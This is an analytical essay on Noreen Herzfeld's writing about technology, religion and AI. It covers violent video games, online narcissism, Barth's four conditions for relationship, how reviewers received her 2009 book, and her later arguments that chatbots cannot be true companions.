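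The article cites a survey of 778 American students in grades four to twelve by the National Institute on Media and the Family. Among the boys, 96 percent played video games regularly. Some 87 percent played games rated M, which the industry considers unsuitable for anyone under 17. These figures justify concern about how many children play violent games, but they weaken the connection with the shooting. If nearly every boy plays video games, a boy who shoots his classmates will almost certainly play them too, whatever led him to do it. Herzfeld remarks that the boy's playing "almost goes without saying", and she admits at the end that nobody may ever know how games affected him.

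Herzfeld grants that a player who kills a character on a screen has neither used nor hurt a real person, so the act seems acceptable under Kantian and utilitarian ethics. She objects on the basis of virtue ethics, which holds that habits form character. She argues that somebody who shoots first for hours every week gets used to the idea of killing and learns to see other people as adversaries. She adds that the US Army hands out a shooting game to attract recruits, and she quotes David Grossman, a retired West Point psychologist, who regards such games as rehearsals for killing. She also compares the invasion of Iraq to a video game, because its planners thought hard about the initial attack and much less about what would follow. This comparison is not evidence that games influenced anyone's decisions.

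A utilitarian would also object to violent games if they made real violence more likely, so the evidence on aggression matters whichever theory one prefers. Herzfeld cited three studies that linked playing time or violent games with later aggression. Much larger analyses since then suggest that any effect is small.

Among the researchers who find a link, Prescott and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* reports that they found violence in games was positively related to aggressive behaviour. Anderson and colleagues pooled experiments and one-off surveys as well as longitudinal studies, and concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression.

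On the sceptical side, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson's *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (2020) pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. It found a correlation of 0.059, which accounts for about a third of one percent of the differences in aggression among young people.

The two sides are closer than their long public quarrel suggests. Even *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, a 2019 paper that accepts a causal link, calls the typical effect "not large". The two sides still disagree about whether such a small association reflects a real influence or flaws in the studies, and whether a small influence would matter when millions of children play.

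None of this shows that violent games lead to murder. *Video shootout* quotes Eugene Provenzo, a professor of education, who told a Senate committee that the victims of school shootings might be the first results of an experiment on children. An American Psychological Association task force later found that violent games were associated with aggression and reduced empathy. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) explains that the task force had insufficient evidence of any link to delinquency or crime.

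Researchers have also tested Herzfeld's claim that simulated killing dulls people's reactions to real suffering. Roy and Coll (2024), in *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*, describe an experiment in which men with little gaming experience played a violent game for a few weeks. Their behaviour and brain activity in response to other people's pain did not change. A 2010 meta-analysis had found short-term losses of empathy, and *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 article, calls the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Herzfeld, however, worries about habits formed over years of play that begin in childhood, and an experiment lasting a few weeks with inexperienced adults cannot rule out that effect.

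### Mastery and loneliness

Herzfeld also criticizes peaceful games. In "God games" such as *SimCity*, a single player builds a town and controls what happens in it. Some quests in the online adventure *EverQuest* require a group, but she thinks players decide things too fast to really collaborate. Both kinds of game encourage players to think they can manage alone if they assert their will. Herzfeld connects this with the "pride of power" that Reinhold Niebuhr saw at the root of sin, in which people imagine that they are self-sufficient. The player of a God game has dominion over a small world and no relationship with anyone in it, which is the combination Herzfeld warns against in chapter 1.

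The objection that controlling a game world alone makes players proud is more interesting than the one about violence, but it would also apply to novelists and model-railway builders, and few people think their small worlds make them proud. Much depends on whether the player also has a life in which other people can refuse her. Herzfeld accepts that games are harmless enough as an occasional pastime, but she worries about how many hours children spend on them. When she wrote the article, the average American child played for nine hours a week. Her *Living in Cyberspace* (2011) cites a later study in which teenage boys averaged eighteen.

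She also calls the world of video games "a very lonely place", without the company of Monopoly or the live opponent of tennis. Her own evidence suggests otherwise, since many of her students told her they played to hang out with friends, and *EverQuest* players had live teammates and opponents. The description fits a child playing *SimCity* alone, but it fits four friends playing together much less well, and it hardly fits the many later games in which players talk to one another throughout.

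### The charge of narcissism

Herzfeld says in the book that online relationships fall well short of what the monotheistic traditions hope for, because narcissism underlies them. Metanexus reports this charge but not her reasoning. Christine Rosen makes a fuller version of the charge in "Virtual Friendship and the New Narcissism", a 2007 essay in The New Atlantis that Herzfeld cited in her 2011 article.

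Rosen bases her argument on how the early social networks worked. In the 1990s, sites such as GeoCities organised their members into virtual neighbourhoods, whereas MySpace and Facebook later organised theirs around personal profiles, so people joined by describing themselves. Users could then collect friends and, on MySpace, rank them in public. One young man with 800 Facebook friends admitted that he always felt competitive about raising the number. Rosen concludes that such sites serve a need for status more than for companionship. She thinks real friendship requires privacy, because friends tell each other things they conceal from everyone else.

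Rosen's argument is convincing about profiles, but people also use these sites to write to one another privately. She concedes that nobody with hundreds of online friends mistakes them all for real ones. She also quotes a college teacher whose students found it easier to keep in touch after their families moved away. The studies she cites are weak. In one survey of 184 people, heavy users felt less involved in their community, but they may have spent more time online because they already felt left out.

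Cook, who reviewed the book and teaches older people to use computers, says Herzfeld also fears that people who meet others less often in person will not acquire the range of social skills they need. This more practical concern could apply even to users who are not vain.

### Barth's four conditions

Herzfeld judges online relationships by Karl Barth's account of what a good relationship is. Barth thought a solitary human being was impossible, because to be human is to meet others. Durheim (2011), in *The Human as Encounter*, explains what Barth required of such a meeting and why.

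- **Meeting face to face.** Two people look each other in the eye, and neither can see without also being seen. Barth wanted them to be equal and open to each other, so he excluded the secret observer who learns about somebody while giving nothing away.
- **Speaking and hearing.** People can look at each other and remain strangers. They come to know each other only when each says who he or she is and also takes in what the other says.
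- **Helping one another.** Here Barth moves from being with people to being for them. He took Jesus as the measure of humanity, and Jesus lived for others. To withhold help is inhuman on this view, and so is to refuse it when someone offers.
- **Doing so gladly.** Gladness is what makes the other three possible, and Barth did not regard it as an optional extra. He contrasted it with neutrality. If people began from a neutral position and then decided whether to welcome one another, relationship would be an accident in human life and not part of its essence.

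Barth derived all this from Christ, and the book is for three faiths, but a reader can accept that friends should listen to and help each other without accepting his reasons. He also owed much of his language of "I" and "Thou" to the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, as Durheim notes. His demand for gladness is harder to accept without his religious reasons, because many people would say that a tired nurse who helps a patient without joy has still treated him humanely.

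Three invented cases show how the conditions work.

A grandmother and her grandson talk by video every Sunday. They see and hear each other, but their eyes never quite meet because the camera is above the screen. She helps him with his French, and he shows her how to pay a bill. He cannot carry her shopping, but the call otherwise meets the conditions well.

Two women who met on a gardening forum have written to each other for six years but have never met in person. They know each other's troubles, and when one lost her job, the other lent her money. They plainly speak to, hear and help each other. But each controls what the other learns, so one could hide an illness for months.

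A widower talks every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend. He confides in it, and the company that runs it may keep a record of what he says, while he sees nobody in return. This is close to the one-sided observation that Barth excluded. The companion can give him advice, but he has no obvious way to help it. It produces glad words, but Herzfeld's argument about emotion left open whether anything lies behind them. The test gives its clearest result in this case because the relationship lacks mutual help and mutual openness, even if the conversation is excellent.

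The test is less clear about the gardeners because it depends on what "face to face" means. If it means looking someone in the eye, it excludes a blind woman. Reading Religion's review of *The Artifice of Intelligence*, Herzfeld's 2023 book on the four conditions, notes that disability theologians have objected to making human relationship depend on sight. Durheim's reading avoids this problem by stressing equality and openness, but two honest correspondents can be equal and open, so the condition would no longer count against a friendship in writing. Fortress Press, the book's publisher, describes the condition as "embodiment". That would include the blind woman and exclude the gardeners, but it would also exclude people whose illness keeps them away from others.

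The theologian Deanna Thompson told the Calvin Institute of Christian Worship that she wrote *The Virtual Body of Christ in a Suffering World* out of her experience of cancer, when her world became very small and she could have little physical contact with the people she loved. For someone in her situation, a message may be the only contact possible. Barth's demand for help counts in favour of the internet here, since it lets friends offer support they could not give in person. In *Do We Image God On-Line?* (2020), Herzfeld applied Barth's conditions to social media and found opportunities as well as challenges.

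### Chatbots and loneliness

Isolated people can now also turn to a machine, which raises Herzfeld's worry about lost human contact in a new form. A survey alone could not settle whether she is right. If people who talked to a chatbot for hours were lonelier than others, loneliness might have driven them to it, just as it might explain the results of the survey of heavy users that Rosen cites. A better test would randomly assign people to have a chatbot or go without one, then track for a year or more how often they saw other people and whether they lost the social skills that Cook mentions.

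No trial of this kind could settle whether the widower has a real relationship, because loneliness is a feeling, and a companion might relieve it completely without meeting Barth's conditions. Herzfeld would probably find that more concerning, since a man who no longer feels lonely has less reason to call on his neighbours. Others may think she expects too much of how a lonely man spends his evenings.

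Herzfeld nevertheless ends the chapter hopefully, writing that it is "not impossible" to turn these technologies into "unequivocal goods in our society" (p. 90, as quoted by Metanexus). The reviewer calls this optimistic, though Herzfeld claims only that it is possible, and an unequivocal good is a high standard. Even the grandmother's Sunday call has a drawback if it becomes the family's reason not to visit.

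## How the book was reviewed and what Herzfeld wrote next

*Technology and Religion* seems to have received only three published reviews, none of them in an academic journal of theology. All three reviewers liked the book, though for different reasons. Kays, who teaches psychology, thought it would help university teachers, as well as counsellors whose clients ask them difficult questions. She strongly recommended it to psychologists who need a brief introduction to religious issues in health care. Cook, writing in the Uniting Church's *Journey*, said that Herzfeld had written for lay people but that her detailed notes would help readers who wanted more. The notes run to about sixteen pages.

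Eduardo Cruz wrote by far the longest review, for the website Metanexus. He found the book easy to follow and thought Herzfeld had made "a good argument of her own crafting" instead of compiling other people's ideas. He recommended it to both specialists and beginners, though he noticed that the prose still read like lectures.

Cruz summarised the chapter on AI without disputing any of its claims about computers or brains, and Cook described it as a chapter about the internet. Neither pointed out the mistake about Libet's timing. Cruz's objections concern the theology and the way Herzfeld put the book together.

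### Cruz's criticisms

Cruz complained most about the lack of a conclusion. The table of contents lists none, and the appendix follows the last section of chapter 5, "Relationship and Responsibility". Herzfeld does finish with a general statement that religion gives people "a platform from which to evaluate our technologies" (p. 140), but Cruz wanted her to apply her theological ideas explicitly to the ethical problems she had described. He also asked where the "giftedness of life", a theme of the medical chapter, fitted in.

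This is a fair criticism because the book offers several tests that can conflict. Chapter 1 has the Amish questions and chapter 3 has Barth's conditions. In chapter 4, Herzfeld leaves Barth out and argues that natural resources are a kind of loan from God. If a remote village replaced its visiting doctor with a video link to a hospital, the villagers would get faster treatment, which counts in favour of the link on the first Amish question. But they would lose the kind of face-to-face meeting that Barth valued. A concluding chapter could have explained which consideration should take priority.

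Because the book had no conclusion to assess, Cruz turned to three questions from its preface. He thought Herzfeld dealt best with the question of what responsibilities people have in a globalising world. He found promising ideas about how to use human creativity well, including the Amish questions, but thought she did not develop them properly. He thought she had neglected the third question, who the "creative creatures" made in God's image are.

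That last verdict is a little harsh, because Herzfeld's abridgement of the AI chapter does say that a human being is a mind and body that make sense only within a web of relationships. But it never mentions the image of God, so readers have to make the connection with Genesis themselves.

Cruz thought Herzfeld had treated the image of God well in *In Our Image* and wondered why she had not built on it. In a review also titled *In Our Image*, Dennis Weiss explains how she had matched each reading of the image with a kind of AI. The reading based on reason corresponds to symbolic AI. Von Rad's reading, in which humans are God's deputies, corresponds to a program that does a single job in place of a person. Barth's reading, based on relationship, corresponds to a machine whose intelligence emerges through dealing with people. Herzfeld found support for the relational view in films. The coldly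 rational computers of *2001* and *Colossus* bring disaster, whereas audiences are fond of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, who are devoted to their friends.

The 2009 chapter on AI keeps the computing half of this scheme, with some changes. Restoring the other half would have answered Cruz but also brought back some problems. Weiss thought Herzfeld had to "warp the field" of AI to make it fit the scheme. Herzfeld used "intelligence", "understanding", "having a mind" and "being a person" interchangeably. She also counted the Turing test as relational, although supporters of symbolic AI relied on it too.

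Weiss's strongest objection was that Herzfeld had left out neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He described them as one of the dominant approaches to AI at the time. The 2009 abridgement also leaves them out. The omission matters far more today than it did to either reviewer, because large language models are neural networks.

Cruz's complaint that Herzfeld never completed the co-creator idea is also justified, especially as she put "co-created" in the subtitle. He suggested she might have discussed Hefner, George Pattison, Susan George and Bronislaw Szerszynski. Her encyclopaedia article partly addresses this complaint. In it, she explains Hefner's view and credits the objection about equality with God to the theologian Victoria Lorrimar. She includes other writers, such as Dorothee Sölle and Carter Heyward, who hold that human creativity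 need not diminish God. She contrasts them with Reinhold Niebuhr, who wrote that a human being "must not aspire to be God". She lists a book that Szerszynski co-edited as further reading, but does not discuss Pattison or George.

The article reports this debate better than it settles it. Herzfeld applies the co-creator idea to a practical question only once, when she discusses contraception. Catholic teaching forbids contraception as contrary to nature, and she remarks that if humans are co-creators, what counts as natural becomes less clear. The idea weakens one argument against a technology but does not help people decide whether to use it.

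She comes closer to completing the idea in Upper House's *AI x Faith*, a recording of a lecture and discussion from March 2026. There she suggests why Genesis has two creation stories. Readers of the first might get "a heck of a swelled head" from learning that they have God's image and dominion over the animals, so the second reminds them that God made them out of dirt. People in Genesis then try to manage alone, with bad results, until God makes a covenant with Noah. On this account, people create well only when they remember that they are creatures and work with God. This position is clearer than the one in the encyclopaedia article, but it still doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether a particular invention meets the standard.

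Cruz was less persuasive about Jacques Ellul. He worried that Herzfeld referred repeatedly to a writer whose criticism of technology several commentators had found sweeping and relentless. But Herzfeld does not share Ellul's gloom. At the start of chapter 1, she quotes him to show that technology is not neutral, then sets aside his 76 questions as too many for most people. Her Amish example also counts against the passage she quotes, in which Ellul says that every technical means conceals "a finality which cannot be evaded". A community that shares one awkward telephone avoids at least some of telephones' usual effects on people. Herzfeld repeats the quotation in the encyclopaedia article without mentioning this difficulty.

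Finally, Cruz disliked the phrase "developing countries" because it came into use when the United Nations was promoting science and technology as the way for poorer countries to advance. He also pointed out that the same technology may harm one such country and help another, and he wanted Herzfeld to consult religious leaders and analysts who lived in these countries.

The book pays more attention to local differences than Cruz implies. Its opening comparison of the flashlight and the dam distinguishes Africa's needs from China's, and it quotes a Sudanese refugee who has used the flashlights. Cook noticed that Herzfeld gives examples of technologies causing harm because their promoters ignored local culture. But the opening compares two technologies, while Cruz asked for a comparison of one technology's effects in two countries. In the encyclopaedia article, Herzfeld adds a little local opinion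 by citing a survey in which people in Malaysia and Singapore feared that parents might use gene editing to give their children blond hair and blue eyes.

### *The Artifice of Intelligence*

Herzfeld's next book on AI, *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), has the unity that Cruz found lacking in the 2009 book. She wrote it for pastors and asks whether a person can have an authentic relationship with an AI and how AI changes relationships between people. She organises the argument around Barth's four conditions, which took up part of one chapter in 2009. She concludes that machines cannot meet these conditions and should remain tools.

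Theologians paid this book more attention. *Practical Theology* reviewed it in 2024, and the *Journal of Ecumenical Studies* and *Word & World* followed in 2025. Michael Toy, who reviewed it for Reading Religion in 2024, praised Herzfeld for countering exaggerated claims about AI with stories of its failures, such as a program that could find tanks only on cloudy days and another that could tell wolves from dogs only if there was snow in the picture.

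Toy nevertheless called the use of Barth "perhaps the book's biggest limitation". Besides the disability theologians' objection about eye contact, he mentioned ecotheologians' complaint that Barth cares too little about nonhuman creation. If they were right, Toy thought, it was not surprising that a book based on Barth treated robots as a threat to good relationships. He did not think this made the book a failure, because Herzfeld had set out to write about technology, not to settle arguments about Barth.

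The disability objection is more awkward for Herzfeld than Toy suggests. In her 2026 lecture, she preferred the relational reading of the image of God partly because it "doesn't leave anybody out". A reading based on reason or useful work might exclude babies, dying people and people with disabilities. But in the same lecture she said Barth's first condition was looking the other person in the eye, which excludes some of the people she wanted to include. She could avoid this problem by requiring mutual openness instead, but the condition would then no longer rule out a machine just because it has no body.

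Toy also found a mistake about China. Herzfeld wrote that the country gives its citizens a "social credit" score, but China had a loose collection of provincial and city policies rather than one national system. Toy said this did not damage the book's overall argument, but he thought it mattered because Herzfeld presented China as a dangerous political enemy and was much more careful when she described the technology industry. Cruz had a similar complaint about Herzfeld's treatment of developing countries, and both reviewers thought Herzfeld had overlooked differences between places.

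### What Herzfeld now says about AI

Herzfeld has changed her mind more than once about whether a computer could have a true relationship with a person. According to Weiss, she thought in 2002 that it could not, because people and computers lack common ground. In 2009 she wrote that the matter "remains to be seen". By 2026 she again thought it could not, and she argued this by applying Barth's conditions to a chatbot that one woman calls her husband.

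The woman can look at the chatbot's picture, but nobody is physically there. They can talk, but she does not know who else receives what she writes. Herzfeld mentioned a South Korean service for widows whose operators turned out to be waiting for the users' credit card numbers. The chatbot can help with words, but "he ain't gonna bring you chicken soup". Herzfeld also argued that it cannot do anything gladly, because gladness requires freedom and feeling.

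Herzfeld argues that an AI is not free because it has to respond as its makers programmed it. This is hard to reconcile with Hefner's description of humans as "created". If God can make free creatures, then having a maker does not by itself rule out freedom. Herzfeld needs some further difference between how God makes people and how engineers make machines. There may well be one, but she does not give it in the lecture.

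Herzfeld's argument about emotion has changed. In 2009 she held that thought itself requires emotion, and cited evidence that psychopaths reason badly without it. In 2026 she compared chatbots to sociopaths, who may lack empathy but "can still be very good at calculating" an acceptable response. She now treats emotion as necessary for relationships rather than for intelligence. This position is stronger because a chatbot's good performance is no longer evidence against it.

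She has also changed her explanation of why machines cannot feel, from their lack of self-consciousness to their lack of bodies. She draws on the psychologist Jerome Kagan's idea that an emotion begins with a perception and a change in the body, which the brain then interprets before deciding what to do. A chatbot has no body to change, but a robot that monitored its own temperature and damage might have something similar, so her argument is stronger for chatbots than for robots.

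Herzfeld's 2009 charge that online friendships are narcissistic now applies to chatbots too. Companies compete for customers, so they build chatbots that agree with their users. Herzfeld borrows the sociologist Sherry Turkle's description of this love as "safe and made to measure" and objects that love should make people grow. In *What Does It Mean to Be Human in the Age of AI?*, an interview The UpWords Podcast released in April 2026, she recalled going to baseball games for a boyfriend's sake, which a chatbot would never have asked of her, and finding them less boring than she had expected.

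Herzfeld was asked at the lecture what had surprised her most in her career, and she named large language models. She had not realised that statistics and a huge quantity of words "could model so much of human thought". This is the closest she has come to correcting the 2009 chapter. But she still denies that such models can lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a program as intelligent as a human in every field. Building on the earlier case for embodied intelligence, she argues that a child playing in a sandbox learns how sand pours, how things fall and what happens when he kicks sand at another child, while a language model learns only from words and pictures, which are one step removed from the world.

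Her example was an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump praying, with six fingers on each hand. Newer image generators seldom make this mistake, even though they still learn about hands from pictures, so the mistake was weak evidence of what they could never learn. She also said that AI does only the first third of a programmer's job, writing the code, and that people must still test and maintain it. Coding agents now run tests and fix the faults they find. Herzfeld has good reason to be cautious about setting limits now, because she has already underestimated once what a model could learn from words.

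In 2009 Herzfeld advised building machines that complement people. She repeated this advice in 2026, citing AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as her model of a good tool. But when the interviewer asked what a beginner should try, she said beginners should not use AI at all. Her main reason was environmental. She said an AI answer from Google uses ten times as much energy as an ordinary search, but she gave no source. The abridged 2009 chapter on AI does not include this objection.

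She was less strict in the lecture. A colleague at her seminary had refused to use AI on principle. She respected this but thought many people could hardly avoid it. She pointed out that anyone who wants an ordinary Google search now has to add an instruction to leave out the AI.
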